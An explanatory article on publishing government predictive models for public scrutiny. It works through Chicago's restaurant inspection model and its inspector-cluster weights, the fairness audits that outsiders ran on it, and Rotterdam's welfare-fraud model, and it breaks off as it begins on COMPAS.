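# Open-sourcing government AI tools: what public scrutiny of predictive models can find

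## Government predictive models and what publishing one involves

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that estimates how likely an outcome is in a new case. Public bodies use such models to decide which restaurants to inspect first, which benefit claims to check and where to send police. Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Some agencies have nonetheless published their models, including the code and data, and outsiders have examined them closely. What outsiders can find depends on how the models work and which parts the agency releases.

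### From past cases to a decision

Building a model starts with records of cases the agency has already dealt with, called the training data. Each record holds the inputs, which are facts staff knew beforehand, and the outcome that followed. A fitting procedure then finds the numbers, called weights or coefficients, that the formula multiplies the inputs by, so that its results match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. When a new case comes in, staff put its inputs through the formula to get a risk score, which they use to rank the case against others.

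A predictive model's score does not by itself determine what an agency does. Chicago's health department has used a model since 2015 to help decide which restaurants to inspect sooner. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that the Director of Food Protection considers the scores alongside other expert knowledge and practical constraints before drawing up a schedule. An official elsewhere might follow the ranking exactly or ignore it, so anyone who wants to know how a model affects people has to find out how officials use its scores as well as how the formula works.

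The outcomes in the training data should also be treated with some caution, because they are only what somebody recorded. Chicago's model estimates whether an inspector will cite a restaurant for a critical violation, which depends on the inspector as well as the kitchen. The records also often cover only the cases that somebody chose to examine. An agency that fits a fraud model to the claims its staff have checked has no outcomes for the claims they approved without checking.

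### Logistic regression, weights and odds ratios

For outcomes that either happen or do not, a common and fairly readable choice is logistic regression, which Chicago also uses. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The model adds up the weighted inputs and treats the sum as the natural logarithm of the odds:

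ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, the x's are the inputs, the b's are their weights, and b₀ is a starting value that applies to every case. The logarithm is there because a sum of weighted inputs can come out as any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Solving for p gives the risk score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Suppose a city inspects rental buildings for heating faults. Its model has two inputs, which are whether the last inspection found a fault (x₁, 1 for yes and 0 for no) and how many years ago that inspection took place (x₂). Fitting the model gives b₀ = −2.0, b₁ = 1.1 and b₂ = 0.2. For a building with a past fault and a three-year gap, the sum is −2.0 + 1.1 + 0.6 = −0.3. The odds are e^−0.3, about 0.74, and the probability is 0.74/1.74, or 43%. For a building with the same gap and no past fault, the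 sum is −1.4, the odds are about 0.25 and the probability is 20%.

The odds for the building with the past fault are three times the odds for the other one because e^1.1 is about 3. The teaching article *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains that raising e to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the input multiplies the odds while the other inputs stay the same. Chicago's largest weight, 1.555, belongs to an input that marks restaurants last visited by one group of inspectors with a high hit rate (the share of inspections that find a critical violation). Since e^1.555 is 4.735, a previous visit from that group multiplies a restaurant's modelled odds by almost five, even if the inspectors found nothing.

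An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds triple, not the probability. In the example the probability rose from 20% to 43%, and for buildings with a ten-year gap the same weight raises it from 50% to 75%. A reader cannot rank inputs by the size of their weights without checking the units. The weight of 0.2 applies to each year, so a gap of six years adds 1.2 to the sum, more than the 1.1 for a past fault. A weight measures an association in the training data and does not show that the input causes the outcome.

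### The layers of a release

"Publishing the model" can mean publishing any of several things. Documentation describes the model's purpose, its inputs and how its makers tested it. Code prepares the data, fits the formula and computes the scores. An agency can release the fitting code but withhold the weights, which are the numbers that fitting produces. Outsiders who have the training data can refit the model and check whether they get the same weights. Once the model is in use, the agency can also publish the outcomes of the cases that staff then handled, and records of what staff did with the scores, including when they overrode them.

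Outsiders need different layers for different checks. Besides fairness and coding errors, they may want to look for a feedback loop, in which a model's output determines what data an agency collects and that data shapes later outputs. They may also want to test a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened under a different decision, such as inspecting on another day.

| Check | What the outsider wants to know | Layers the check needs | Layers that make the answer firmer |
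|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do some people get higher scores for reasons unrelated to their own risk or conduct? | Weights, to see what raises a score; training data that show group membership, to compare error rates | Code; outcome data; records of staff use |
| Feedback loops | Do earlier scores shape the data behind later ones? | Training data from successive versions; outcome data; records of which cases staff picked because of a score | Code and weights, to simulate several rounds |
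| Counterfactual claims | Would a different decision have led to a different result? | Documentation of how the agency worked out its claim; the test cases it used; outcome data | Code; records of whether staff followed the scores |
| Coding errors | Does the program compute what its makers intended? | Documentation; code | Weights and some data, to rerun the program |

A reader checking a model for fairness may object to a heavy weight on something people cannot control, even without seeing any case records. But to establish that the model errs more often for one group than for another, the reader needs case records that show who belongs to which group. Those records are personal data, so an agency has good reason to withhold them.

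General schemes for grading openness cover little of what happens after launch. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which the Linux Foundation published, sorts 17 components into three classes. The lowest class covers the model's structure, weights and documentation, the middle one adds most of the code, and the top one adds the datasets. None of the 17 components is a record of real-world outcomes or staff decisions. That may be acceptable for a model that anyone can download and test, but reviewers of a government model need those records to examine feedback loops and counterfactual claims.

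The US federal government's AI inventories have a similar gap. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) follows the inventory as it grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Entries often named who could review or correct an output but rarely explained how officials weighed that output against other evidence. Agencies reported established training for the system's operators in fewer than one in five "high-impact" uses.

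### Kinds of access

An open-source release publishes code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a definition of open-source AI proposed by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The proposed definition takes 11 of the Linux Foundation's components and attaches licensing requirements to them. Chicago put its code and training data on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, but the release was partial because the city disguised its inspectors' identities and kept the dates of its inspection cycles secret.

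Governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use, but a register entry only describes a system, which discloses much less than publishing the model. British officials write their entries to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which distinguishes the tool that staff use from the model inside it and the data behind the model. They must give the type of model, but about two sentences on the data are enough. According to the guidance, writing an entry takes three to five hours once the facts are gathered. The government designed the form to stay general to protect suppliers' intellectual property, so an entry need not include any of the model's weights.

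Other countries' registers are no more detailed. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records, including 133 from the UK, 1,507 from the Netherlands and 3,611 from the US. Every register gave a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the French and US registers had a field for outside evaluation, and only the US register had one for appeals. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) notes that the Dutch publication standard has no dedicated field for training data. It also notes that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 list logistic regression as an example of something that is not AI. A register that adopted that definition could omit a model like Chicago's.

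Some agencies may want serious scrutiny without publishing their systems. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests letting researchers or civil society groups examine the systems in a secure setting, much as statistical offices already do with sensitive records about individuals. The auditors could then see personal data that no open release would contain, but the agency picks the auditors, and nobody else can repeat their work. Kannan and colleagues propose a variant for Chicago's unpublished data in which outsiders develop a test on public or simulated data and authorised staff run it on the real records.

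Finally, journalists or litigants may use a freedom-of-information request or a court order to obtain a model that the agency never meant to publish. They get only what the law makes the agency release, which may be code without data, or a version the agency has since replaced. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) favours adapting freedom-of-information laws to cover code, but concedes that reading the code often reveals little, because many systems can only be assessed in use.

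### The argument for publication, and the main doubt

Kannan and colleagues, three researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argued for open release based on their work on Chicago's food inspection model. They write that even if developers have the best intentions and have considered bias, feedback loops and counterfactual analysis, "open-sourcing the tool facilitates public scrutiny and the addressing of potential problems". They add that the problems they found could do more harm in other public services.

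Chicago's developers left complaint-driven inspections out of the training data to avoid one source of bias, but the model's largest weights still concern the inspector rather than the restaurant. The 2019 paper on the model is decent evidence that careful developers overlook things and that outsiders with the files can spot them. It is weaker evidence that anyone then fixes the fault, since it ends with recommendations. The paper describes itself as the first independent analysis, and it appeared four years after the city deployed the model in 2015.

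The argument draws on an idea from software development. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay first presented in May 1997, Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system written by thousands of loosely organised volunteers, worked as well as it did. His answer was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the project. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he reasons that each additional user strains a program in a slightly different way and brings different skills to it, so a bug that baffles its author will look obvious to someone. The idea has since been applied to government software. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025), a paper on the agency's forecasting software, cites Raymond for the view that outside review helps to find bugs. The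 British government's guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* says that public code lets a wider set of reviewers identify issues.

The comparison with Linux is weaker than these documents suggest. The volunteers Raymond described ran the program themselves and noticed when it crashed, and Torvalds sent their corrections back out to them, sometimes within a day. A restaurant owner or benefit claimant does not run the model that scores them, and an unfair weight does not cause a crash. Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording of Linus's Law because the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it. He thought finding the problem was harder, but with a government model, understanding it may well be the harder part.

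The main doubt about publishing a model is that people can see a system without understanding it, and that neither seeing nor understanding it gives them the power to change it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, raise the first point as an objection to transparency in general. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, conclude that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what an agency discloses. Chicago had such an audience, but it still depended on the city. Kannan and colleagues saw in the public data that hit rates had risen after 2015, but they had to meet the officials in person to learn a likely reason, which was that the department had made changes after feedback from the state's health authorities. They could recommend that the city stop using the inspector inputs, but only the city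 could remove them.

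## Chicago's restaurant inspection model and what the city released

Chicago has over 15,000 restaurants, groceries, schools and other establishments that handle food. When the city built its model, it had about 32 inspectors, called sanitarians, according to Tom Schenk, then its chief data officer. *Food Inspection Forecasting*, the city's introduction to the project, puts the load at nearly 470 establishments per inspector.

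City law calls for an inspection at least every six months. In practice, the health department aimed to visit most establishments twice a year and lower-risk ones once a year or every other year, but it missed even those targets. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found in *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments…* that fewer than half of high-risk establishments got their two required inspections in 2015, and only 24.8% of low-risk ones got a visit in two years. Kannan and colleagues say the model changes only the order of inspections, on the grounds that the department eventually inspects every establishment. With a backlog of that size, establishments low in the order may also have gone without a visit that year.

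A $1 million prize that the charity Bloomberg Philanthropies awarded the city in 2013 partly funded the model. A local non-profit, Civic Consulting Alliance, connected the city with data scientists from the insurer Allstate, who volunteered their time. The team interviewed inspectors and then looked for useful predictors in the city's existing records. It tested a first version in early 2014 and that summer finished a second, which became the published model.

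### What the model predicts, and from what

The developers fitted the model to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. They tested it on 1,637 more from September and October 2014, which the department had carried out in its usual order. The city's claim that the model helps find violations seven days sooner comes from reordering those 1,637 inspections on paper.

The model predicts whether inspectors will cite a restaurant for at least one critical violation. Until July 2018, Chicago's food code had 14 critical violations, defined as immediate health hazards, along with 15 serious and 16 minor ones. Inspectors found a critical violation in 14.1% of the inspections used to train the model. The model treats all 14 alike, though they differ a good deal in kind and frequency. From 2010 to 2018, inspectors cited food at the wrong temperature in 9.3% of routine inspections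 but cited staff with infections only eight times in total.

The model has 16 inputs. Six indicate which group of inspectors is involved, and the other ten describe the establishment, its neighbourhood and the weather. Kannan and colleagues list the weights of those ten as follows, with odds ratios in the last column.

| Input | Weight | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violation at the last inspection | 0.427 | 1.53 |
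| Serious violation at the last inspection | 0.302 | 1.35 |
| Time since the last inspection | 0.097 | 1.10 per year |
| Age of the business licence | −0.164 | 0.85 |
| Licence for drinking alcohol on the premises | 0.411 | 1.51 |
| Licence to sell tobacco | 0.171 | 1.19 |
| Daily high temperature | 0.005 | 1.005 per °F |
| Burglaries nearby in the last 90 days | 0.002 | 1.002 per unit |
| Sanitation complaints nearby in the last 90 days | 0.002 | 1.002 per unit |
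| Requests nearby to replace garbage carts in the last 90 days | −0.004 | 0.996 per unit |

The temperature weight is small per degree, but a day at 90°F adds 0.3 more to the sum than a day at 30°F, about as much as a past serious violation. The three neighbourhood inputs are harder to judge because the developers smoothed the events across the map instead of just counting them. Nearer events therefore count for more, and the developers also capped the results.

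Published accounts of this simple model's inputs conflict. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the developers' list of weights with the figures for past serious and past critical violations swapped, which would make a serious violation count for more than a critical one. Kannan and colleagues describe licence age as a yes-or-no input for licences more than four years old, which would lower an older business's odds by 15%. The developers' slides, the City of Chicago's *Food Inspections*, instead describe it as an age in years, capped at four, which would give a business with a four-year-old licence about half the odds of a new one.

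Published weights also let outsiders check what officials tell the public. In *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*, a PBS report from February 2016, Thompson quotes Schenk as saying that places with a tobacco licence were less likely to have violations, probably because their owners wanted to protect a valuable licence. But the published weight for a tobacco licence is positive, so having one raises a place's risk score. Schenk may have been describing the raw violation rates, which can be lower for licence holders even when the weight, which holds the other inputs constant, is positive. A shop owner who relied on the interview would still wrongly believe that a tobacco licence lowers the model's risk score.

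### The six inspector clusters

The city's internal model had a separate input for each inspector. For the public version, the developers sorted the inspectors into six clusters named after lines of Chicago's rail system. Kannan and colleagues' paper gives hit rates and weights that show how much the clusters differ.

| Cluster | Training inspections | Hit rate | Weight | Multiplies the odds by |
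|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 | 4.74 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 | 2.59 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 | 1.22 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 | 0.78 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 | 0.50 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 | 0.27 |

An ordinary logistic regression would leave out one cluster and measure the others against it. Chicago's developers used a variant that penalises large weights, which pulls them towards zero and allows each of the six clusters to have its own weight. With no baseline cluster, the simplest way to see what the weights do is to compare two clusters.

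Suppose a restaurant with the brown label has a 10% risk, which is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Changing only the label, from brown to purple, adds 1.555 + 1.306 = 2.861 to the sum. That multiplies the odds by e^2.861, or about 17.5, so the new odds are 1.94 and the probability is 1.94/2.94, or about 66%.

A critical violation at the last inspection would have moved the same restaurant from 10% to only about 15%. Critical and serious violations together would have moved it to 19%, regardless of which of the two weights belongs to which type of violation. The restaurant would have had to go uninspected for more than 29 years for the time since its last inspection to add as much as the change of label. Kannan and colleagues consider this reliance on the label unfair to restaurants, and Singh and colleagues trace unequal treatment of the city's neighbourhoods to it.

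Both papers list the model's weights but leave out the starting value, b₀. A reader can use the weights to work out how much higher one restaurant's predicted risk is than another's, but not the probability for either, so the example has to assume the 10%. Anyone who wants the actual probabilities can refit the model from the city's files.

### Whose cluster counts

The two papers disagree about which inspector the label refers to. Kannan and colleagues say it is the one who made the previous visit, while Singh and colleagues say it is the one who carries out the inspection the model is predicting. A restaurant owner's complaint would be quite different depending on which paper is right, because the score would depend on either the last inspector or the next one.

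For the data behind the weights, the evidence favours Singh and colleagues' view that the inspector label belongs to the inspector who performed the inspection, not the previous one. The city's introduction to the project lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors. Kannan and colleagues' own paper counts the inspections that each cluster performed, and the counts add up to 17,075, the whole training set. Singh and colleagues also found that inspectors from different clusters had visited most of the establishments over the four years. If the label belonged to the previous inspector, that mixing should have narrowed the gap in hit rates between clusters, and a gap of 40.6% to 2.4% would be hard to explain.

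The program may have worked differently in daily use. Thompson reports that Gerrin Cheek Butler, the city's director of food protection, used the scores to assign inspectors to restaurants. The program therefore needed an inspector as an input for each restaurant before Butler had assigned one. The City of Chicago slides show that current inspector data went into the live scores, but not which inspector the program used. One guess is that it used the last inspector to visit, an obvious choice that would explain Kannan and colleagues' description.

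A smaller disagreement concerns how the developers formed the clusters. Kannan and colleagues write that they grouped inspectors by their weights in the internal model, and the slides confirm this. Singh and colleagues write that the developers told them the grouping used violation rates alone. The choice of measure makes little practical difference, since inspectors who cite more often tend to get higher weights, and the six clusters fall in the same order on both measures.

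### What went online and what stayed private

The city set up its GitHub repository in September 2014. It holds the code, a snapshot of the data, and reports on the method and the test, according to the City of Chicago's guide to the repository, *Food Inspections Evaluation*. The developers numbered the scripts in the order they run, from downloading the records to fitting the model and scoring current businesses. A user can refit the model without the downloads by running a single script on the stored data. The reports recalculate their figures from the data, so a reader can trace a number in the text to the code that produced it.

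Most of the source records are also on the city's open data portal, and the city updates most of these datasets nightly. They include business licences, crimes, sanitation complaints, garbage cart requests and the inspections themselves. The inspection records include details the model did not use, such as the business's name and the inspector's written account of each violation. They also continue past the model's launch. Kannan and colleagues used 50,462 routine and 17,088 complaint inspections from January 2010 to June 2018, including several years of outcomes that the developers could not have had in 2014.

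In *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015), the city's chief information officer, Brenna Berman, said that the public could download everything needed to replicate the research. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*, an account from a Harvard programme on city government, went further and said that all the data came from the public portal. Both claims are nearly right. Weather data was not on the portal, but the city put a copy in the repository. The main exception to both claims is the information about individual inspectors, which the model's largest weights are based on.

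The city withheld inspectors' identities to protect their privacy. Outsiders can refit the clustered model, but they cannot refit the internal one or check whether an inspector belongs in a given cluster. They also cannot see how much inspectors within a cluster differ. If one inspector in the purple cluster cites 60% of restaurants and another cites 30%, the published model gives both the same weight, while the internal model probably gave them different weights. Kannan and colleagues call the public version "nearly identical" to the one in use. That description is fair for most inputs but least certain for the inspectors.

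The city also withheld the dates of upcoming inspections, including the date ranges of its inspection cycles, because routine inspections must be unannounced. A restaurant owner could use the published model to estimate how risky the city considered the business, but not when an inspector would arrive. The guide to the repository doesn't mention any record of the schedules officials made from the scores. Without such a record, an outsider cannot tell how often Butler followed the ranking.

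### Use and upkeep since 2015

The date when the department began using the model is uncertain. Kannan and colleagues give January 2015. Data-Smart City Solutions wrote in May 2015 that the model was still becoming part of the department's operations, and the mayor's office announced on 30 July that the department was "now using" it. A before-and-after comparison that treats January as the launch may therefore include, in the "after" period, some months when officials were not yet relying on the scores.

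By February 2016 the model was in regular use. Butler told Thompson that the scores updated continuously and that the department sent inspectors to the highest-scoring places first. By then, Montgomery County, Maryland, had become the first government other than Chicago's to try the code.

In July 2018 Chicago changed its food code, including the violation categories that the model was built to predict. The published target is any of the violations numbered 1 to 14 under the old code, so anyone retraining the model on newer inspections must first decide which new violations correspond to the old ones. In 2019 Kannan and colleagues described the model as still in place, asked whether it would carry over to the new code, and recommended that the department match the old violations to the new ones.

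The public version shows little sign of upkeep after that. In August 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded that the repository had last been changed on 15 April 2019. Other users had made 130 copies of it. In March 2019, Kannan had reported on GitHub that the training and test data included schools, hospitals and other facilities besides restaurants. That report was still open in 2024 and was the most recent unresolved one.

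It is unclear whether the department still ranks restaurants with the model in 2026. The repository has been abandoned, but the department could have updated its internal version without publishing the changes, replaced the model, or gone back to scheduling by hand. The city still publishes its inspection results. The dataset, *Food Inspections*, has records from January 2010 to the present, and its entry in the US government's data catalogue was updated in April 2026.

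## Testing fairness with published code and data

Chicago published enough of its restaurant model for outsiders to repeat the city's own test. They can score the 1,637 test inspections and sort them from highest score to lowest, but they still have to decide whom the order should be fair to. Kannan and colleagues asked whether it was fair to restaurants, while Singh and colleagues asked whether it was fair to people living near the restaurants.

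### Fairness to restaurants

In the test set, 99 restaurants had the purple label, which marks the inspectors with the highest hit rate. When Kannan and colleagues sorted the inspections by score, all 99 were in the first 234 places, regardless of the restaurants' own records. A random order would have put about 14 of them there.

Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for a critical violation, about three times the average rate in the training data. But purple inspectors usually cite critical violations at close to that rate, so the result does not show that the model had picked out unusually dangerous kitchens.

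Kannan and colleagues argue that restaurants have no control over who inspects them, so the inspector should not affect the score. But the harm to any one restaurant is fairly small. The model changes the date of a routine visit, and an owner with a clean kitchen loses little if the inspector comes in September instead of October. The same objection would be much more serious for a model that decides whether someone is investigated.

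### Fairness to residents

Singh and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago circulated their analysis in 2021 and presented a revised version at a conference in October 2022. They start from the purpose of inspections, which is to protect customers. The sooner an inspection finds a hazard, the less time people who eat nearby are exposed to it.

Singh and colleagues adapted two definitions of fairness from research on yes-or-no decisions. Demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of every group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the cases in each group that actually have the outcome, such as restaurants with a violation. Because a schedule eventually reaches every restaurant on it, they measured time instead of shares.

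Let T be the number of days from the start of the period to an inspection, let A be the group a restaurant belongs to, and let Y equal 1 if the inspector found a critical violation. E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "among cases where". Their version of demographic parity requires equal expected time to inspection for any two groups a and b:

E[T | A = a] = E[T | A = b]

Their version of equal opportunity requires equal expected time to detecting a violation:

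E[T | A = a, Y = 1] = E[T | A = b, Y = 1]

A schedule can meet the requirement for equal time to inspection and still fail the one for equal time to detection. This happens if inspectors visit two regions equally early on average but reach the dirty kitchens first in one region and last in the other. Singh and colleagues put more emphasis on detection because the city built the model to find violations sooner.

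The city had tested its model on a single two-month window, in which a regional gap could easily arise by chance. Singh and colleagues divided the data into 19 periods of 60 days and dropped three with incomplete data, leaving 16. In each period, they reordered the inspections as the city had, giving the earliest dates to the restaurants with the highest scores. They kept the number of inspections per day and the inspector for each restaurant the same. They then used ZIP codes to assign the restaurants to nine regions of the city.

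In the inspectors' actual order, the time to detection was about the same in every region. Under the model's order, inspectors would have found violations sooner than the citywide average in four regions and later in five, including two where they would have been at least 10 days later. If the model's overall gain in these periods was close to the seven days that the city reported, residents of those two regions would have been better off without the model.

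Time to inspection followed the same pattern. Favoured regions got all their inspections earlier, including the ones that found nothing. Much of their advantage therefore came from inspecting whole regions earlier, and less from picking out the riskiest restaurants within them.

### Strict inspectors or worse kitchens

Whole regions move because inspectors work in limited parts of the city. Singh and colleagues published how many inspections each cluster made in each region. The table below shows these counts as shares for purple and blue, the two clusters with the highest hit rates, and for brown, the cluster with the lowest.

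| Region | Inspections | Share by purple or blue | Share by brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,143 | 46% | 2% |
| Far North | 3,434 | 38% | 8% |
| South | 1,020 | 35% | 5% |
| Far Southeast | 716 | 22% | 3% |
| Central | 3,489 | 22% | under 1% |
| Far Southwest | 973 | 18% | 35% |
| West | 2,989 | 12% | 14% |
| Southwest | 1,799 | 7% | 27% |
| Northwest | 1,256 | 5% | 30% |

The model favoured the North and Far North most. The four regions at the bottom of the table are ones that it delayed.

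This would be reasonable if purple inspectors worked where the kitchens were worse. Kannan and colleagues could not rule that out for Chicago, although they cited Tennessee research that found large differences among 190 inspectors. Singh and colleagues tested it by looking at restaurants that inspectors from different clusters had visited at different times. If the kitchens explained the difference, a purple and a brown inspector should find violations about equally often at the same restaurant.

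When a brown inspector visited a restaurant first and a purple inspector visited it second, the purple inspector was far more likely to be the only one to find a violation. The purple inspectors also found more when they came first, so kitchens getting worse between visits cannot explain the gap. At restaurants visited by more than one cluster, hit rates ranged from 40.2% for purple to 2.5% for brown, almost the same as in the full data.

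This is strong evidence, because each restaurant is compared with itself. But it covers only the places where the clusters' territories overlap, and the data contain no purple inspections in the Northwest or Southwest. It also doesn't show which inspectors are right. Brown inspectors may miss hazards, or they may get owners to fix problems on the spot instead of writing citations, which Singh and colleagues note is within an inspector's discretion.

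### Race and income

Chicago is highly segregated, so Singh and colleagues expected the regional gaps to produce racial ones. For each racial group, they averaged the delays across restaurants, weighting each delay by the group's share of the population in the surrounding census area. The model's order slightly favoured areas with more white and Black residents and slightly delayed those with more Hispanic residents. These differences were much smaller than the ones between regions.

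For income, the model helped people earning under $15,000 least and people earning over $90,000 most, but the margins of error were too wide for these differences to be reliable. Inspections of the most expensive restaurants also seemed to come earlier, though that group had only 92 inspections. Singh and colleagues call the results for both race and income "essentially a null result".

That does not show that the model is free of racial or economic bias. The calculation assumes that a restaurant serves the people who live around it, but many customers come from elsewhere. Singh and colleagues suspect that their regions were too large, or that their way of linking restaurants to residents was inadequate. The city's files describe restaurants and neighbourhoods, so finding out who eats at each restaurant requires other data.

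### Six attempts at a repair

Outsiders who can rerun a model can also try to fix it. Singh and colleagues tested six repairs on the same 16 periods. Four refit the model, and the last two in the table keep the city's model but change how officials would use its scores.

| Repair | Time to detection across inspector clusters | Time to detection across regions |
|---|---|---|
| Refit without the inspector labels | Smaller gaps; purple still earliest, brown still latest | No clear improvement |
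| Refit with a limit on how far scores can vary with the label | Brown close to average | The four late regions improve; North and Far North fall slightly behind average |
| Refit with a fairness rule for two groups of clusters | Less even than with the limit | Close to the result with the limit |
| Refit with guarantees for every possible group | Similar to the limit | Similar to the limit |
| Keep the model, ignore the labels when scoring | Much as with the guarantees; purple earliest, brown latest | Much as with the guarantees |
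| Keep the model, reorder within each cluster | Purple–brown gap negligible | Gap between North and Northwest closed |

Other inputs carry some of the same information as the inspector labels, so the obvious fix of dropping the labels may not remove all of the inspectors' effect. For example, purple inspectors write more citations, so a restaurant in purple territory is more likely to have a past violation on record. When the model is refitted without the labels, the weight on past violations can absorb part of the inspectors' effect.

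The next three repairs use methods that other researchers had designed to deal with this. The first limits the covariance (how closely two quantities move together) between the inspector label and the model's weighted sum. Singh and colleagues tried five limits and kept the one with the fairest result. The second method accepts only two groups, so they had to merge purple, blue and orange into one group and the remaining clusters into another, and nothing then stopped the model from favouring purple over orange. The third combines several models and does not need anyone to name the groups in advance. It guarantees each possible group a result in proportion to what the best model for that group alone would achieve.

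Reordering within clusters gave the most even result of the six, and it needs no new model. Suppose purple inspectors have visits on days 1 and 3, to restaurants with risks of 30% and 50%. Brown inspectors have visits on days 2 and 4, to restaurants with risks of 2% and 6%. The city's method sorts all four visits together by risk, so the purple visits take days 1 and 2. The average purple visit moves from day 2 to day 1.5, and the average brown visit from day 3 to day 3.5.

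When restaurants are reordered within clusters, the purple inspectors stay on days 1 and 3 and visit the 50% restaurant first. The brown inspectors stay on days 2 and 4 and visit the 6% restaurant first. The average inspection day remains day 2 for the purple inspectors and day 3 for the brown inspectors.

The method works because every restaurant in a cluster has the same label, so the label cannot affect the order within the cluster. Each cluster also keeps its original dates, so its average time to inspection cannot change. The model only orders restaurants that the same group of inspectors will visit, so it can no longer delay a whole region because of which inspectors work there.

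This fairness costs some speed. Singh and colleagues compared the average number of days to find a violation, μ, with a measure of unfairness that adds up how far each group's average, μᵢ, lies from it:

d = Σ |μᵢ − μ|

The city's order was the fastest but the least fair to the clusters, while the original order was the slowest but the fairest. Reordering within clusters fell in between. Singh and colleagues plot the averages on a chart that runs from 18 to 30 days but don't give exact figures. They found that ignoring the labels when scoring also gave a good balance of speed and fairness, and they consider neither this nor reordering within clusters clearly better. For regions, all four refitted models offered a worse balance.

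Some of the lost speed may not matter much. The city's order looks fast partly because it puts the inspectors who write the most citations first, and a citation from a strict inspector may signal less danger than a clean report from a lenient one. Singh and colleagues could reorder only within clusters because the city had withheld its inspectors' identities. The health department knows who they are, so it could apply the same method to each inspector's list.

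### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Few governments let outsiders rerun a model in this way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes that independent evaluations of systems public bodies actually use are still comparatively rare. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism organisation, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries in search of similar models. Only Rotterdam shared its trained model, which Lighthouse Reports then examined with the magazine WIRED.

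From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. Officials investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Investigators could search people's homes, and the city cut benefits or demanded large repayments over small errors. A high score therefore had far more serious consequences for these people than an early inspection has for a restaurant.

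The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. Such a model has no single weight for gender, because the effect of being a woman depends on the answers to other questions. The reporters had to run the model to find out how gender affected the score.

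Rotterdam first released the code that built the model and a list of its inputs, and then released the model over the course of a year. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. Lighthouse Reports found that the web page behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. The reporters kept the data for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

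They ran two tests. One was another check of demographic parity, comparing how often each group scored above a high-risk threshold. For the other, they made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was listed as a man in one and as a woman in the other, so any difference in the scores had to come from gender.

With everything else equal, the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men, and people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. The two tests sometimes produced very different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the parents' higher risk therefore came from other characteristics parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

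The city withheld the record of which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the reporters could not calculate error rates for each group or check whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud. With Chicago's data, by contrast, Singh and colleagues could separate inspections that found violations from those that did not. The reporters could still find one serious weakness in Rotterdam's model from the inputs alone. Age had the most influence on the score, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

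Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had found the same. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model by the time the reporters got it. According to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city paused it in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could lead to biased results. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public had to wait six years after the model's launch for a full picture of how it worked.

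### The COMPAS dispute

In the best-known dispute over whether a risk score is fair, outsiders had data on outcomes but not the formula. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculations secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of defendants in Broward County, where officials use them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica then matched the scores with later arrests.

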